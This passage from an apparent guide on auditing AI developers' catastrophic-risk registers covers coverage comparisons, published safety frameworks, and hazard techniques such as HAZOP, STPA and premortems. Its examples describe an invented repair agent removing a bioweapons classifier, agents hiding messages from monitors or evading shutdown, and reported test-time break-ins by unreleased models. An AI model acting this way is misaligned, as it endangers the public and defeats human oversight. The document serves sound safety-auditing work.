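
Both percentages include partial matches. If only full matches count, the register covers four of the eight, or 50%.

The gaps need different responses. The company might explain the missing multi-agent entry by saying that it tests its agents one at a time. This doesn't show that the risk is absent, because customers may run hundreds of agents together or have them negotiate with other companies' agents. The auditor can check usage records to see whether customers do this.

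The other gap, concentration of power, leads to a dispute about criteria. It could mean a government or company using AI to entrench itself beyond challenge. The audited company could fairly object that its own threshold excludes this, as it could with election manipulation. The auditor would then have to challenge the threshold instead of the register's entries.

Suppose the company responds to these results by adding seven minor entries, one for each uncovered subdomain that the auditor had not marked. They might include slower answers in some languages, spam comments written with the model, and bad publicity from users who abuse a chatbot. The last would count towards the welfare of AI systems, although it concerns the company's reputation.

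| | Before | After seven minor entries |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 subdomains | 15 (62.5%) | 22 (92%) |
| Eight potentially catastrophic subdomains | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) |
| The same eight, full matches only | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) |

Seven new rows, which someone could write in an afternoon, have raised the overall figure by almost 30 percentage points without addressing either of the serious gaps. The auditor should therefore name the missing subdomains beside any percentage.

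The catastrophic figure is harder to inflate, but it depends on which risks the auditor marks as catastrophic. Disinformation and influence at scale was a borderline case in this example. If the auditor had marked it too, the register would have covered six of nine catastrophic risks, or 67%, before the company added any entries. After the additions, the entry on spam comments might have counted as a partial match, although it does not cover a model that sways an election. Where the EU Code applies, the auditor should report the omission of harmful manipulation separately.

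### What developers' published frameworks cover

Outsiders can't run this comparison on a real frontier developer's register, but the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues did something similar with published safety frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On risk identification, the median score was 16% and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32%. A framework that combined the best practice from the twelve on each criterion would have scored 47%.

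Of the twelve companies, nine monitored two to four domains of risk, typically some combination of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four, but OpenAI scored higher for coverage, partly because it divided loss of control into narrower risks, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests.

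A short list is reasonable in a document that is only about catastrophes. It is more telling that most companies did not explain why they left risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as being measurable, but did not explain how the excluded risks failed to meet them.

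Cohere, a Canadian developer, did explain why it left out radiological and nuclear risks and autonomous AI. It said studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Collman and colleagues' objection to Anthropic's omission of persuasion applies here too, but an auditor can at least debate a stated reason. Cohere still scored 7% for risk identification overall, one of the lowest scores.

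None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding new domains of risk, and all scored 0% or 10% on this. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up something new, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a search for kinds of risk outside its existing categories. This suggests that an auditor shouldn't use other developers' frameworks as the main outside list, because a company could match all of its competitors and still miss the same risks they do.

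The study measures what companies have promised in public, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company that searches hard for new risks but doesn't say so in its framework would score zero. They note that Anthropic may be an example. It described open-ended red-teaming in research from 2022, but they did not know whether the practice had continued and did not score such research. They also checked whether each commitment was present but did not assess its quality.

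The scoring also involves judgement. On their scale, 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed", and two sensible people could easily choose differently. One researcher scored the risk identification criteria and others reviewed the results. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so an auditor who doubts a score can check it. I would be wary of reading much into a gap of a few points between two companies, but the near-zero scores for finding new domains are too consistent to come from chance differences in scoring.

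Some of the scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Anthropic's risk reports must now explain its choice of threats, so it might well score higher for justifying its choices. The study also left out a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* may be newer than the version scored. Before using a score, an auditor should compare the framework's current text with the passages the study quotes.

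### What a comparison with lists cannot find

A comparison by subdomain can overlook a missing scenario if the register covers another one in the same subdomain. The repository puts malware, nerve agents and nuclear weapons in one subdomain, so the example register's entry on biological weapons counts as covering the whole subdomain, although no entry mentions chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison also overlooks the break-ins during testing, because they fit under AI pursuing its own goals, which the entry on loss of control already matches.

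More lists of categories won't necessarily solve this. Ziosi and colleagues observe that taxonomies of AI risk are multiplying, yet most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The repository's other classification, by cause, helps more. It sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the result is intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment, which Slattery and colleagues take to mean use by customers and not just by developers. An auditor can sort the register's catastrophic entries the same way and look for combinations that have no entries. In the example register, the entries on biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights all involve people who intend harm, and the entry on loss of control concerns agents that customers use. No entry covers unintended harm that an AI system causes before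 deployment, such as the break-ins during testing.

The published lists also include few risks in this area. Of the risks in the repository, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. Only 2% involve an AI causing an unintended result before deployment. An auditor who divided their time in proportion to the database's contents would spend very little of it on the kind of failure that several developers disclosed in 2026.

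Lists compiled from published documents cannot include hazards that nobody has published, and they can take a while to include newly published ones. After three rounds of revision, the MIT researchers considered their categories complete for the risks they had collected. Their 23 subdomains did not yet include one for multi-agent risks, which they added later. Their search criteria add to the delay because they generally exclude documents about a single category of risk, where a new hazard is likely to appear first.

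The way people use lists of risks can worsen the false sense of completeness that Koessler and Schuett warned about in 2023. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains in their repository as a checklist in design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment", and documenting how the organisation addresses each relevant subdomain to demonstrate due diligence. Both uses are sensible, but a checklist can't ensure that every risk is considered, and a company that knows the auditor's checklist can write its register to fit. The auditor can reduce this problem by not revealing one of the lists, such as a recent set of incidents, until the company has submitted its register.

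## Checking how the developer looks for hazards without precedent

Outside lists won't include hazards that nobody has published, so the developer has to look for them itself. Few developers promise to do this. SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks it studied at or near zero for finding new kinds of risk. An auditor can check whether the developer used techniques that could find an unfamiliar hazard and whether anyone took the results seriously.

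Most of these techniques come from chemical plants, aircraft and large engineering projects. They usually help a group notice hazards that one of its members half knew about, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) calls "unknown knowns". They rarely uncover hazards that nobody in the group had any idea of.

### Guidewords and what-if questions

A HAZOP team starts with a written description of how a system should work and divides it into steps. For each step the team takes a property, such as quantity, timing or permission, and combines it with a guideword: no, more, less, part of, reverse, other than, late. Each combination suggests a deviation from the plan. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what harm would follow and what currently prevents it.

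The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is looser and faster. A facilitator goes through the same steps with questions such as "What if the agent received this task twice?" and the group follows up on any answers that seem worrying.

Both techniques find departures from a plan, so they suit an AI agent with a defined job better than a general-purpose model. They are also weak at finding harm from a system that works as planned. A model that gives a poisoner excellent chemistry advice may not have deviated from its design. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a competence-based hazard, "succeeding at something we don't want".

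### A guideword analysis of an AI agent

Suppose the company behind the example register has an agent that repairs faults in its internal software. The agent receives a fault report, finds the code responsible, writes and tests a change, sends it to an engineer for approval and deploys it. This agent and all the details below are invented.

The team reaches the approval step. The plan is that an engineer reads the whole change and approves it before it goes live.

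| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | What currently prevents harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A change goes live without approval | The agent uses an emergency route meant for outages | A password, which sits in a file the agent can read |
| More | The agent submits 300 changes a day, and the plan assumed 20 | Other teams start sending it work | Nothing; engineers approve changes unread |
| Part of | The engineer sees only part of a change | The approval screen shows code but hides settings files | A monthly test of the safety classifiers, which uses only short requests |
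| Other than | Someone other than an engineer approves | An engineer has handed the job to a second agent | A rule against it, which nobody enforces |

An engineer who helped build the approval screen supplies the cause in the "part of" row. The screen hides settings files because they used to change about twice a year. The team asks what an agent could do with a setting that nobody sees. Someone suggests that an agent handling a fault report about slow replies could trace the delay to the biological-weapons classifier and change a setting so that long requests skip it. The change would pass its tests, because they measure speed and correct answers, and the monthly classifier test would miss the gap too. Nobody would have acted maliciously and no part would have broken, but a user could get dangerous help from the public product. Such a gap could plausibly last for months, as the one in Anthropic's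 contractor chats did.

The team turns this row of its worksheet into a draft entry.

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The repair agent changes a setting so that some public requests skip the classifier; a user gets help to make and release a pathogen, killing more than 50 people |
| Cause | The approval screen hides settings files, and tests of changes don't cover safeguards |
| Owner | The head of internal tools, by name |
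| Likelihood | Not yet known; the owner will search the agent's last 2,000 changes for edits to safeguards by 15 January 2027 |
| Severity | 50 to several thousand deaths, if an attacker finds the gap before staff do |
| Controls | The agent lost permission to edit settings files on 25 November 2026; the monthly test will include long requests from January |
| Remaining risk | The owner will decide after the search |
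| Review date | 15 January 2027, or sooner if the agent gets new permissions |
| Source | Session of 24 November 2026, sheet 3, "approval: part of" |

This would be the register's 61st entry. The company could reasonably add it instead as a new cause under the existing entry on biological weapons. Somebody would have to be responsible for the repair, because that entry lists the classifier as a control and omits the possibility that the company's own agent might remove it.

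An analysis with six steps, three properties and seven guidewords has 126 combinations, which would take more than six hours at three minutes each. Many combinations make no sense and can be dismissed in a few seconds, but a team that records a full analysis of a complicated agent in 40 minutes has probably skipped most of it.

### Backwards from a loss

Other techniques start with the disaster and look for its causes. To draw a fishbone diagram, a group writes the disaster at the "head", adds a bone for each type of cause, such as people, software, rules and suppliers, and keeps asking what could lead to each cause.

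A fault tree also uses logic to show how causes combine to produce a loss. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes four steps. Analysts name the loss, join its immediate causes with "and" or "or", break those causes down until they reach basic events, and list the smallest sets of basic events that would produce the loss.

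For example, the loss might be that a thief copies the model's weights unnoticed. This requires access to the weights and an alarm that fails to go off. The thief could get access through a stolen password or by planting instructions that an agent follows. The alarm might fail because someone has switched it off or because the copying is too slow to trigger it. Two ways to get access and two ways to defeat the alarm make four smallest sets, each with two events. If the agent that can reach the weights can also switch off the alarm, one set of planted instructions could cause both events. An analyst who treated them as independent would badly underestimate the chance of the theft.

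Backward reasoning only works for losses that somebody has named. It also works poorly for feedback loops. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that fishbone diagrams are ill-suited to non-linear interactions such as competitive dynamics, in which one company's rush makes its rivals speed up, which makes the first company rush more.

### Control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw who or what controls each part of the system, showing the commands that go down and the information that comes back. Next, they look for commands that could be unsafe and work out how each one could come about.

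A command can be unsafe in four ways, which a supervisor's power to pause an AI agent illustrates:

- The supervisor doesn't pause the agent when necessary, because the dashboard shows it as idle.
- The supervisor pauses it when that is harmful, halfway through moving a hospital's records.
- The pause comes too late, after the agent has passed the job to another agent.
- The pause ends too soon, because the software restarts any agent that has been idle for an hour.

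In all four cases, every part may be working as its designers intended. A fault tree that lists only broken parts would probably miss these cases, as would failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail. STPA depends on the diagram, however, and analysts who don't know that agents can pass jobs to one another won't draw that connection.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, fault trees and FMEA in an experiment with 21 students, split at random into three groups of seven. The students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time. There was no significant difference in how easy they found the techniques to use. A longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily include the one that would be most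 dangerous to omit. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the industry's standard process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. That result fits the theory behind STPA, but Leveson invented the technique.

### Varying one aspect of an AI system at a time

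Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method for AI. They sort a system's features into four categories: its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (the tools, inputs and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors work down from these categories to individual hazards, which they then examine in three ways.

In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level and hold everything else constant. With the repair agent, they might keep its skills as they are and suppose it had the widest access anyone might realistically give it, including to payments and staff messages. They then ask which new harms become possible. Next they restore its real access and raise its knowledge of computer security instead.

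Competence-incompetence analysis covers harm from doing something too well and harm from doing it badly. The repair agent might speed up replies very effectively by removing a safeguard, or it might misread a fault report and delete the logs. In aspect interaction analysis, assessors look at combinations of aspects, such as access to settings together with knowledge of how the company monitors its agents.

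Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers' frameworks focus on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and cover affordances and the setting in which people use the models less systematically. This method corrects that imbalance. Its weakness is a lack of depth, which Wisakanto and colleagues accepted deliberately because they preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also supply example hazards and tell assessors to add their own, so an auditor should worry if a company's results contain only the supplied examples. None of the experiments described here compared this method with the others.

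### Premortems and the 30% figure

In a premortem, a group imagines that its project has already failed. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), written by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes a procedure in which a senior member explains the plan and a facilitator then announces that it has failed disastrously. Everyone silently writes down reasons for the failure for up to 20 minutes. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and only then discuss what to do. An AI developer might ask its staff to imagine that it is December 2027, the repair agent has caused a national emergency and the company has closed.

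Advocates often say that premortems improve people's ability to identify risks by 30%. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which had a more modest result. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study does not show whether the extra ones were any good. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares the study with Gary Klein's 2007 description of it in the *Harvard Business Review*, which said that imagining the event had happened improved the ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%. EFCOG, relying on Klein's article, repeated the figure as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

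Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. Expert judges scored the results blind. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the "black swans" that the real project's planners had missed. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the study's hypothesis tests.

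This is unusually relevant because the judges knew what had later gone wrong. But there were at most about 25 teams, and a fuse is a much narrower subject than a frontier model.

It is less clear that a premortem works better than asking for the worst case. Peabody (2017) compared the two in *Improving Planning*. In one experiment, with 72 people, the number of reasons they gave did not differ significantly between the methods. In another, 82 people gave more reasons in the premortem. The methods led people to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a company could sensibly use both.

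Premortems also make people less confident in their plans, which may be useful in itself. Collins describes an experiment with 178 students in which premortems reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference in confidence between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, though confidence is a poor substitute for a count of the hazards found.

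Across three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck. An AI company's list might therefore include many skilled hackers and hostile regulators but say little about the company's own untested settings. Auditors should check for this, which they can do in a few minutes by sorting the causes into those the company controls and those it doesn't.

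### Scenarios, experts, scanning and open-ended testing

A scenario exercise runs forwards from an opening situation, with the group making decisions and then learning what happened next. For example, the group might first be told that a rival's agents are ignoring their operators, and an hour later that some of its own customers have connected their agents to the rival's. Such exercises are good at exposing interactions and confusion about who has authority to act. They are limited by the organiser's imagination, because the group mostly explores the story it is given.

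Structured expert elicitation collects judgements without letting the most senior person sway the others. Each expert answers privately, sees the others' answers without names, discusses them and then revises their own answer privately. A developer could ask a power engineer, a fraud investigator and a virologist how an agent with a bank account might do serious harm in their fields. They may know of weaknesses that no AI researcher would think of, but can easily miss a hazard that falls between their fields. An auditor should ask for the first-round answers, because a final consensus tends to leave out a strange hazard that only one expert named.

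Horizon scanning is a regular search of research papers, incident reports and other companies' disclosures for early signs of new hazards. It should lead to responses like Anthropic's, which promptly reviewed its test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Scanning can't find a hazard that has left no trace elsewhere. To check that a company does it, an auditor can look for a list of sources and a dated decision about each warning sign, including decisions to do nothing.

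In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed list of failures to check for. They might give the repair agent an ordinary task in a copy of the company's network and read everything it does, instead of marking the task passed or failed. This can reveal behaviour that nobody has imagined, which is a big advantage over techniques that depend on discussion. But Wisakanto and colleagues stress that testers often can't tell whether they have found everything a model can do, and that more capable models may detect a test and adapt to it. Someone also has to read the transcripts promptly, or a break-in can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's first one did.

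### How much a single session misses

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared SWIFT with a hospital version of FMEA at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, analysed the same description of the service on the same day with the same facilitators. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in six hours, including lunch. Each group found fewer than half of the other's risks. Their findings also overlapped little with the risks already known from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board.

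The experiment can't separate the effect of the technique from the effects of the people and the time available. An earlier study by Shebl and colleagues, which Potts and colleagues summarise, suggests that the people matter a great deal. Two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care and drew similar maps of it, but they identified only a few of the same risks and rated their severity differently.

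These results look much worse than the 5% miss rate that the Process Improvement Institute reported for chemical plants. That figure covers expert teams and major accidents in a mature industry, whereas the clinic's staff had never used such methods and listed hazards of every size. Sessions at AI developers are probably closer to the clinic's, since the staff may know a lot about AI but very little about HAZOP.

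EFCOG's records from the Savannah River nuclear site show that premortems identified 313 of the 425 risks in project registers, or 74%, and later reviews added the rest. But the 425 include only risks that somebody eventually found, so premortems may have caught a much smaller share of all the risks. The later reviews found major and minor risks in similar proportions, so the premortems hadn't missed only trivial risks.

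Using only one technique is therefore weak evidence of a thorough search, although it is common. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies used only one. A developer should combine techniques with different starting points, such as STPA for the agent's controls and a premortem for the whole launch.

### Telling real use from a ritual

Safety engineers call an empty hazard search "paper safety", a term *Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies to bureaucratic exercises that rubber-stamp a conclusion. A tidy report of a hazard session proves little, because one person could have written it in an afternoon without holding the session.

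The auditor should start with the raw output: photographs of the notes, the worksheet with its blank and crossed-out rows, or the file's version history. Real sessions produce messy notes and many risks. The 39 premortems that EFCOG studied produced between 11 and 60 risks each, averaging 32. If a session's notes contain only eight hazards, all in polished wording and already in the register, somebody probably copied them from it. If the list thins out towards the end, the auditor can also ask whether the group ran out of time. The SWIFT group at the warfarin clinic found 16 risks in the first step and five in the last, while the FMEA group found eight in the first and twelve in the last.

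The hazards a group rejected are better evidence of how widely it searched than the ones it kept. A group with no rejected hazards to show either didn't consider enough unlikely ones or didn't keep a record. For each rejected hazard, the auditor looks for a reason specific enough to check, such as "the agent has no access to the payment system" rather than "unrealistic".

The attendance list should include people from outside the team. EFCOG recommends adding a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. An auditor should interview that person, ideally first, and ask what they contributed and what the team did with it. If the wild card can't remember speaking, their attendance is weak evidence that the team considered an outside view.

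The auditor can then pick five worrying hazards from the raw notes and look for the resulting register entries or the reasons for leaving them out. The auditor can also pick five catastrophic entries from the register and ask where each came from. EFCOG could calculate its 74% only because the projects had recorded which technique found each risk. If an AI developer has held ten sessions and none produced an entry, the sessions have had no effect on the register.

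Auditors can also ask managers which entry surprised them. A manager who can name one, and can show a message from the time questioning it, has probably read the results. Naming none is weaker evidence that a manager hasn't read them, since an experienced manager may have expected most of the list.

Even an honest session may not change any decisions. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, but surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. The auditor should therefore look for at least one decision that changed because of a session, such as a withdrawn permission or a delayed launch.

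### Repeating a session

The strongest test is to have an independent group repeat a small part of the work. The auditor chooses one system, gives the group the documents the original team had, and withholds the original results. Half a day is enough for a narrow scope. The group needs a different facilitator, because one who remembers the first session could steer the second towards the same answers. Potts and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own experiment.

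Two people then match the lists separately, as they would with an outside list, and should allow partial matches. Potts and a colleague reached a kappa of only 0.48 before they added a category for partial matches, partly because one list had "Unaware of patient transport needs" where the other had a broader entry for failing to identify special requirements.

In an invented result for the repair agent, the new group lists 30 hazards.

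| Where the auditor finds the hazard | Number |
|---|---|
| In the register | 2 |
| In the original session's notes, with a reason for leaving it out | 13 |
| Nowhere | 15 |

Two honest groups at the warfarin clinic disagreed at least as much, so the 15 new hazards don't show that the original session was a sham. The auditor should ask how many of the 15 could reach the company's threshold for catastrophe. If three could, the auditor can report those three omissions by name, however good the original session was. The auditor should also look for patterns. If most of the new hazards concern the approval step, for example, the original team may never have analysed it.

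The 13 hazards in the notes are good evidence that the original session was real. If the first group had recorded only the two that reached the register, the auditor would have reason to doubt that. The auditor can also use the overlap for a capture-recapture estimate, with the caveats already given.

### Speculative hazards and the watch list

Managers may object that imaginative exercises never end. A two-hour session on a warfarin clinic produced 61 risks, so a developer with 30 agents could collect about 1,800 in a couple of weeks. Many would be far-fetched, and reviewing them would leave staff less time for known dangers. A clever group can also connect almost any fault to a catastrophe if nobody challenges the steps in between.

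The objection is right about the raw output, but most of that output need not go into the register. Hospitals already screen such lists. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a SWIFT study that found 102 risks. The study's participants judged that the top 20 recommendations would cover about 75% of the total estimated risk. Those estimates were judgements, though, and people may wrongly give a low score to a hazard they have never seen. For unprecedented hazards, it is safer to screen by severity first and consider likelihood later.

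A company could do this in four steps:

1. Merge duplicates.
2. Set aside any hazard whose worst credible outcome falls well below the threshold for catastrophe, and deal with it through the ordinary process.
3. For each remaining hazard, write down the path from cause to harm, one step at a time.
4. If every step is possible now, draft a register entry. If one step isn't yet possible, or nobody has seen it happen, put the hazard on a watch list. If a step contradicts something the company has checked, discard the hazard and record why.

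Writing out the path removes most of the far-fetched cases, because the people who proposed them can't supply the intermediate steps. It will sometimes remove a real hazard too, which is one reason to keep the discarded cases.

A watch list records hazards that don't yet justify an entry, together with the evidence that would change this. These two items are invented.

| Hazard | Missing step | What would move it to the register | Who checks |
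|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' agents pass one another instructions that the company's monitors can't read | The company has seen no case among its customers | One case in its logs, or a published test in which agents do this unprompted | Head of monitoring, monthly |
| An agent rents its own computers and keeps running after the company shuts it down | The company's agents can't open accounts or make payments | A product team proposes to give agents a way to pay | Head of security, quarterly |

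Someone can check 20 such items in an hour or two a month, but the list can also become a place to put awkward hazards and ignore them. An auditor should ask when anyone last moved an item off the list, and should independently check whether two or three of the triggers have been met. If the product team gave agents a payment card in September and the second item is still on the watch list in December, nobody has been checking its trigger.

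## Testing whether measurable risks have displaced the rest

A company can identify an unfamiliar hazard in a workshop and still leave it out of the register that the board approves, sometimes because nobody could quantify it. Risks with data, such as data-centre outages, are easier to score, discuss and defend afterwards. If they displace the others, the register may look well run while omitting much of what could cause a catastrophe.

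### Power's argument

The primary risk in auditing is that a client's accounts are wrong. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) argued that auditors were increasingly preoccupied with a secondary risk, that they would lose money or their reputation if the accounts turned out to be wrong. He saw the same shift in other professions, in companies and in government.

His argument has four steps:

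1. When something goes wrong, people look for someone to blame. Rowe, in *Is risk management dangerous?*, a review of the longer essay that Power published the same year, emphasises that they judge experts with the benefit of hindsight.
2. A judgement that turned out badly is hard to defend, but an expert who followed a procedure can point to it. Experts therefore rely more on procedure, which Power considered completely rational for each of them.
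3. Procedures need records. Staff start to worry about whether they can show that they complied, and have less time for the primary risk.
4. Frank opinions go "underground", or appear in coded form with disclaimers. Power's example was university references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to check applicants.

Before the lecture, Power wrote in *Risky business*, an Accountancy Age article, that control systems tend to emphasise risks that "are known and can be measured" at the expense of unknown or unpredictable threats. This is his most important point for a risk register. He called the tendency well known and gave no data.

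In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis, Power argued that company-wide risk management had concentrated on leaving an auditable trail inside each organisation, and so had dealt badly with the ways organisations depend on one another. At worst, he argued, the security it offered was an illusion. An AI developer could have the same problem with multi-agent risks, because part of the danger lies in other companies' systems.

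### How well the evidence supports it

Power relied on examples and did not count what companies' registers contained. He had read 20 years of accountancy magazines and noticed that risk management became a regular topic only in the mid-1990s, but he called these observations impressionistic. The closest evidence for AI is the narrow range of categories that Stelling and colleagues found in published frameworks. That fits Power's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies wrote about the risks they thought were worst. An auditor should therefore treat displacement as a hypothesis to test at each company.

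There is also a good case that procedure improves judgement. Power accepted that outside pressure helps assure the quality of professional work, because it gives people a way to challenge that work. At Carillion, a formal peer review found that a hospital contract was losing money, but managers overrode it on their own judgement. The Macondo engineers made their riskiest late decisions without formal assessment. In both cases, people needed to take the existing process more seriously.

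Fear of blame can also lead a company to spend too much on a risk that has never occurred. Rowe's example is the year 2000 problem, when people worried that older software would misread the date. In his experience, most people close to the systems thought a modest effort would be enough, but a company that had spent £30 million could say it had not taken the problem too lightly. Press coverage had made a visible failure too embarrassing to risk. Secondary risk management may therefore favour publicised risks as much as measurable ones. An AI developer might have a large file on biological weapons, because regulators ask about them, and nothing on an obscure weakness in its own tools.

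### Four ways a risk can drop out

A risk may disappear for several reasons, which need different remedies.

The simplest cause is a scoring rule. If the register's software requires a likelihood from 1 to 5 and a source for it, an employee with no data has to invent a figure or drop the risk. The missing risks will then be those without data, whichever team they belong to. This is easy to fix by accepting "unknown" as an answer, along with a plan for finding out more.

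Fear of litigation affects wording as well as content. Staff may soften a sentence like "Our agents could switch off a safeguard and we might not notice for weeks", or only say it aloud, because it would look terrible in court if it later happened. Published frameworks create a similar incentive. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising less. But the law can also encourage disclosure, because investors can sue over risks that a company failed to mention. This helps to explain the length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus.

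Managers may also avoid owning a risk they can't reduce, especially if their pay depends on improving the scores of their entries. Loss of control is an obvious candidate, because Stelling and colleagues found that developers' measures against it were mostly open research directions. Several developers included it anyway, perhaps because outsiders kept asking about it. A risk that no outsider has heard of is easier to leave out. Auditors can look for proposed risks that went from team to team without finding an owner and then disappeared.

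The last cause is how committees spend their time. Outages and fraud produce new figures to discuss every month, while a hazard that has never occurred produces none. Its entry usually stays in the register, but the text doesn't change from one version to the next.

### Measurability at OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, includes measurability among its five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

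The condition is about measuring what a model can do, which is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. OpenAI can test how well a model finds security flaws without knowing how likely anyone is to use it to black out a city. But the condition could exclude dangers that don't depend on a single testable skill, such as the effects of thousands of customers' agents interacting. A risk could also fail one of the other four criteria, so an auditor should ask which criterion ruled it out.

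A framework can still list risks that don't meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI says it is investing in ways to understand and test them. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers' 2025 frameworks, OpenAI's tracked categories were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its research categories included long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks.

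OpenAI's list of research categories is a reasonable answer to the worry that a company won't study risks it can't measure, and so won't learn how to measure them. To check whether OpenAI is actually working on these categories, an auditor can ask how much it has spent on each one and whether any has ever become a tracked category.

Events in the summer of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI did track hacking ability, so the failure looks at least as much like an ordinary misjudgement of a measurable capability as an effect of the measurability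 condition. That condition may still have contributed, since long-range autonomy was only a research category.

A measurable threshold had a large effect soon afterwards, when OpenAI decided on 7 August that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and kept many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The threshold wasn't the only cause, since the break-in had already prompted some of the new safeguards. Still, a company would probably find it harder to justify such expense for a vague worry with no threshold.

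OpenAI's criteria may soon change. The company wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, described another framework in preparation, based on structured arguments about risk. Such arguments could cover a danger that no test measures well, because they can draw on other kinds of evidence.

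OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published on 28 May, covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so an auditor would need to know which one the internal register follows.

Cohere set aside autonomous AI in February 2025 on the grounds that the studies were methodologically immature. An auditor should ask whether anyone has reconsidered that decision since the break-ins by AI models in 2026. The framework from Cohere (2025) also describes private deployments in which the company has no access to customers' data or computing environments. When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) stressed "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers, who have good reasons to want this privacy. But the privacy also prevents Cohere from seeing how its models behave in those deployments,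 so its own products won't supply much of the better evidence about autonomous AI that it may be waiting for.

Anthropic's 2025 policy described persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments, in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Version 3.4, from July 2026, no longer includes that sentence and still has no threat model for persuasion. The changelog doesn't mention persuasion, and its entry for version 3.0 only calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic writes that the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns, but the policy itself no longer gives a specific reason for omitting persuasion.

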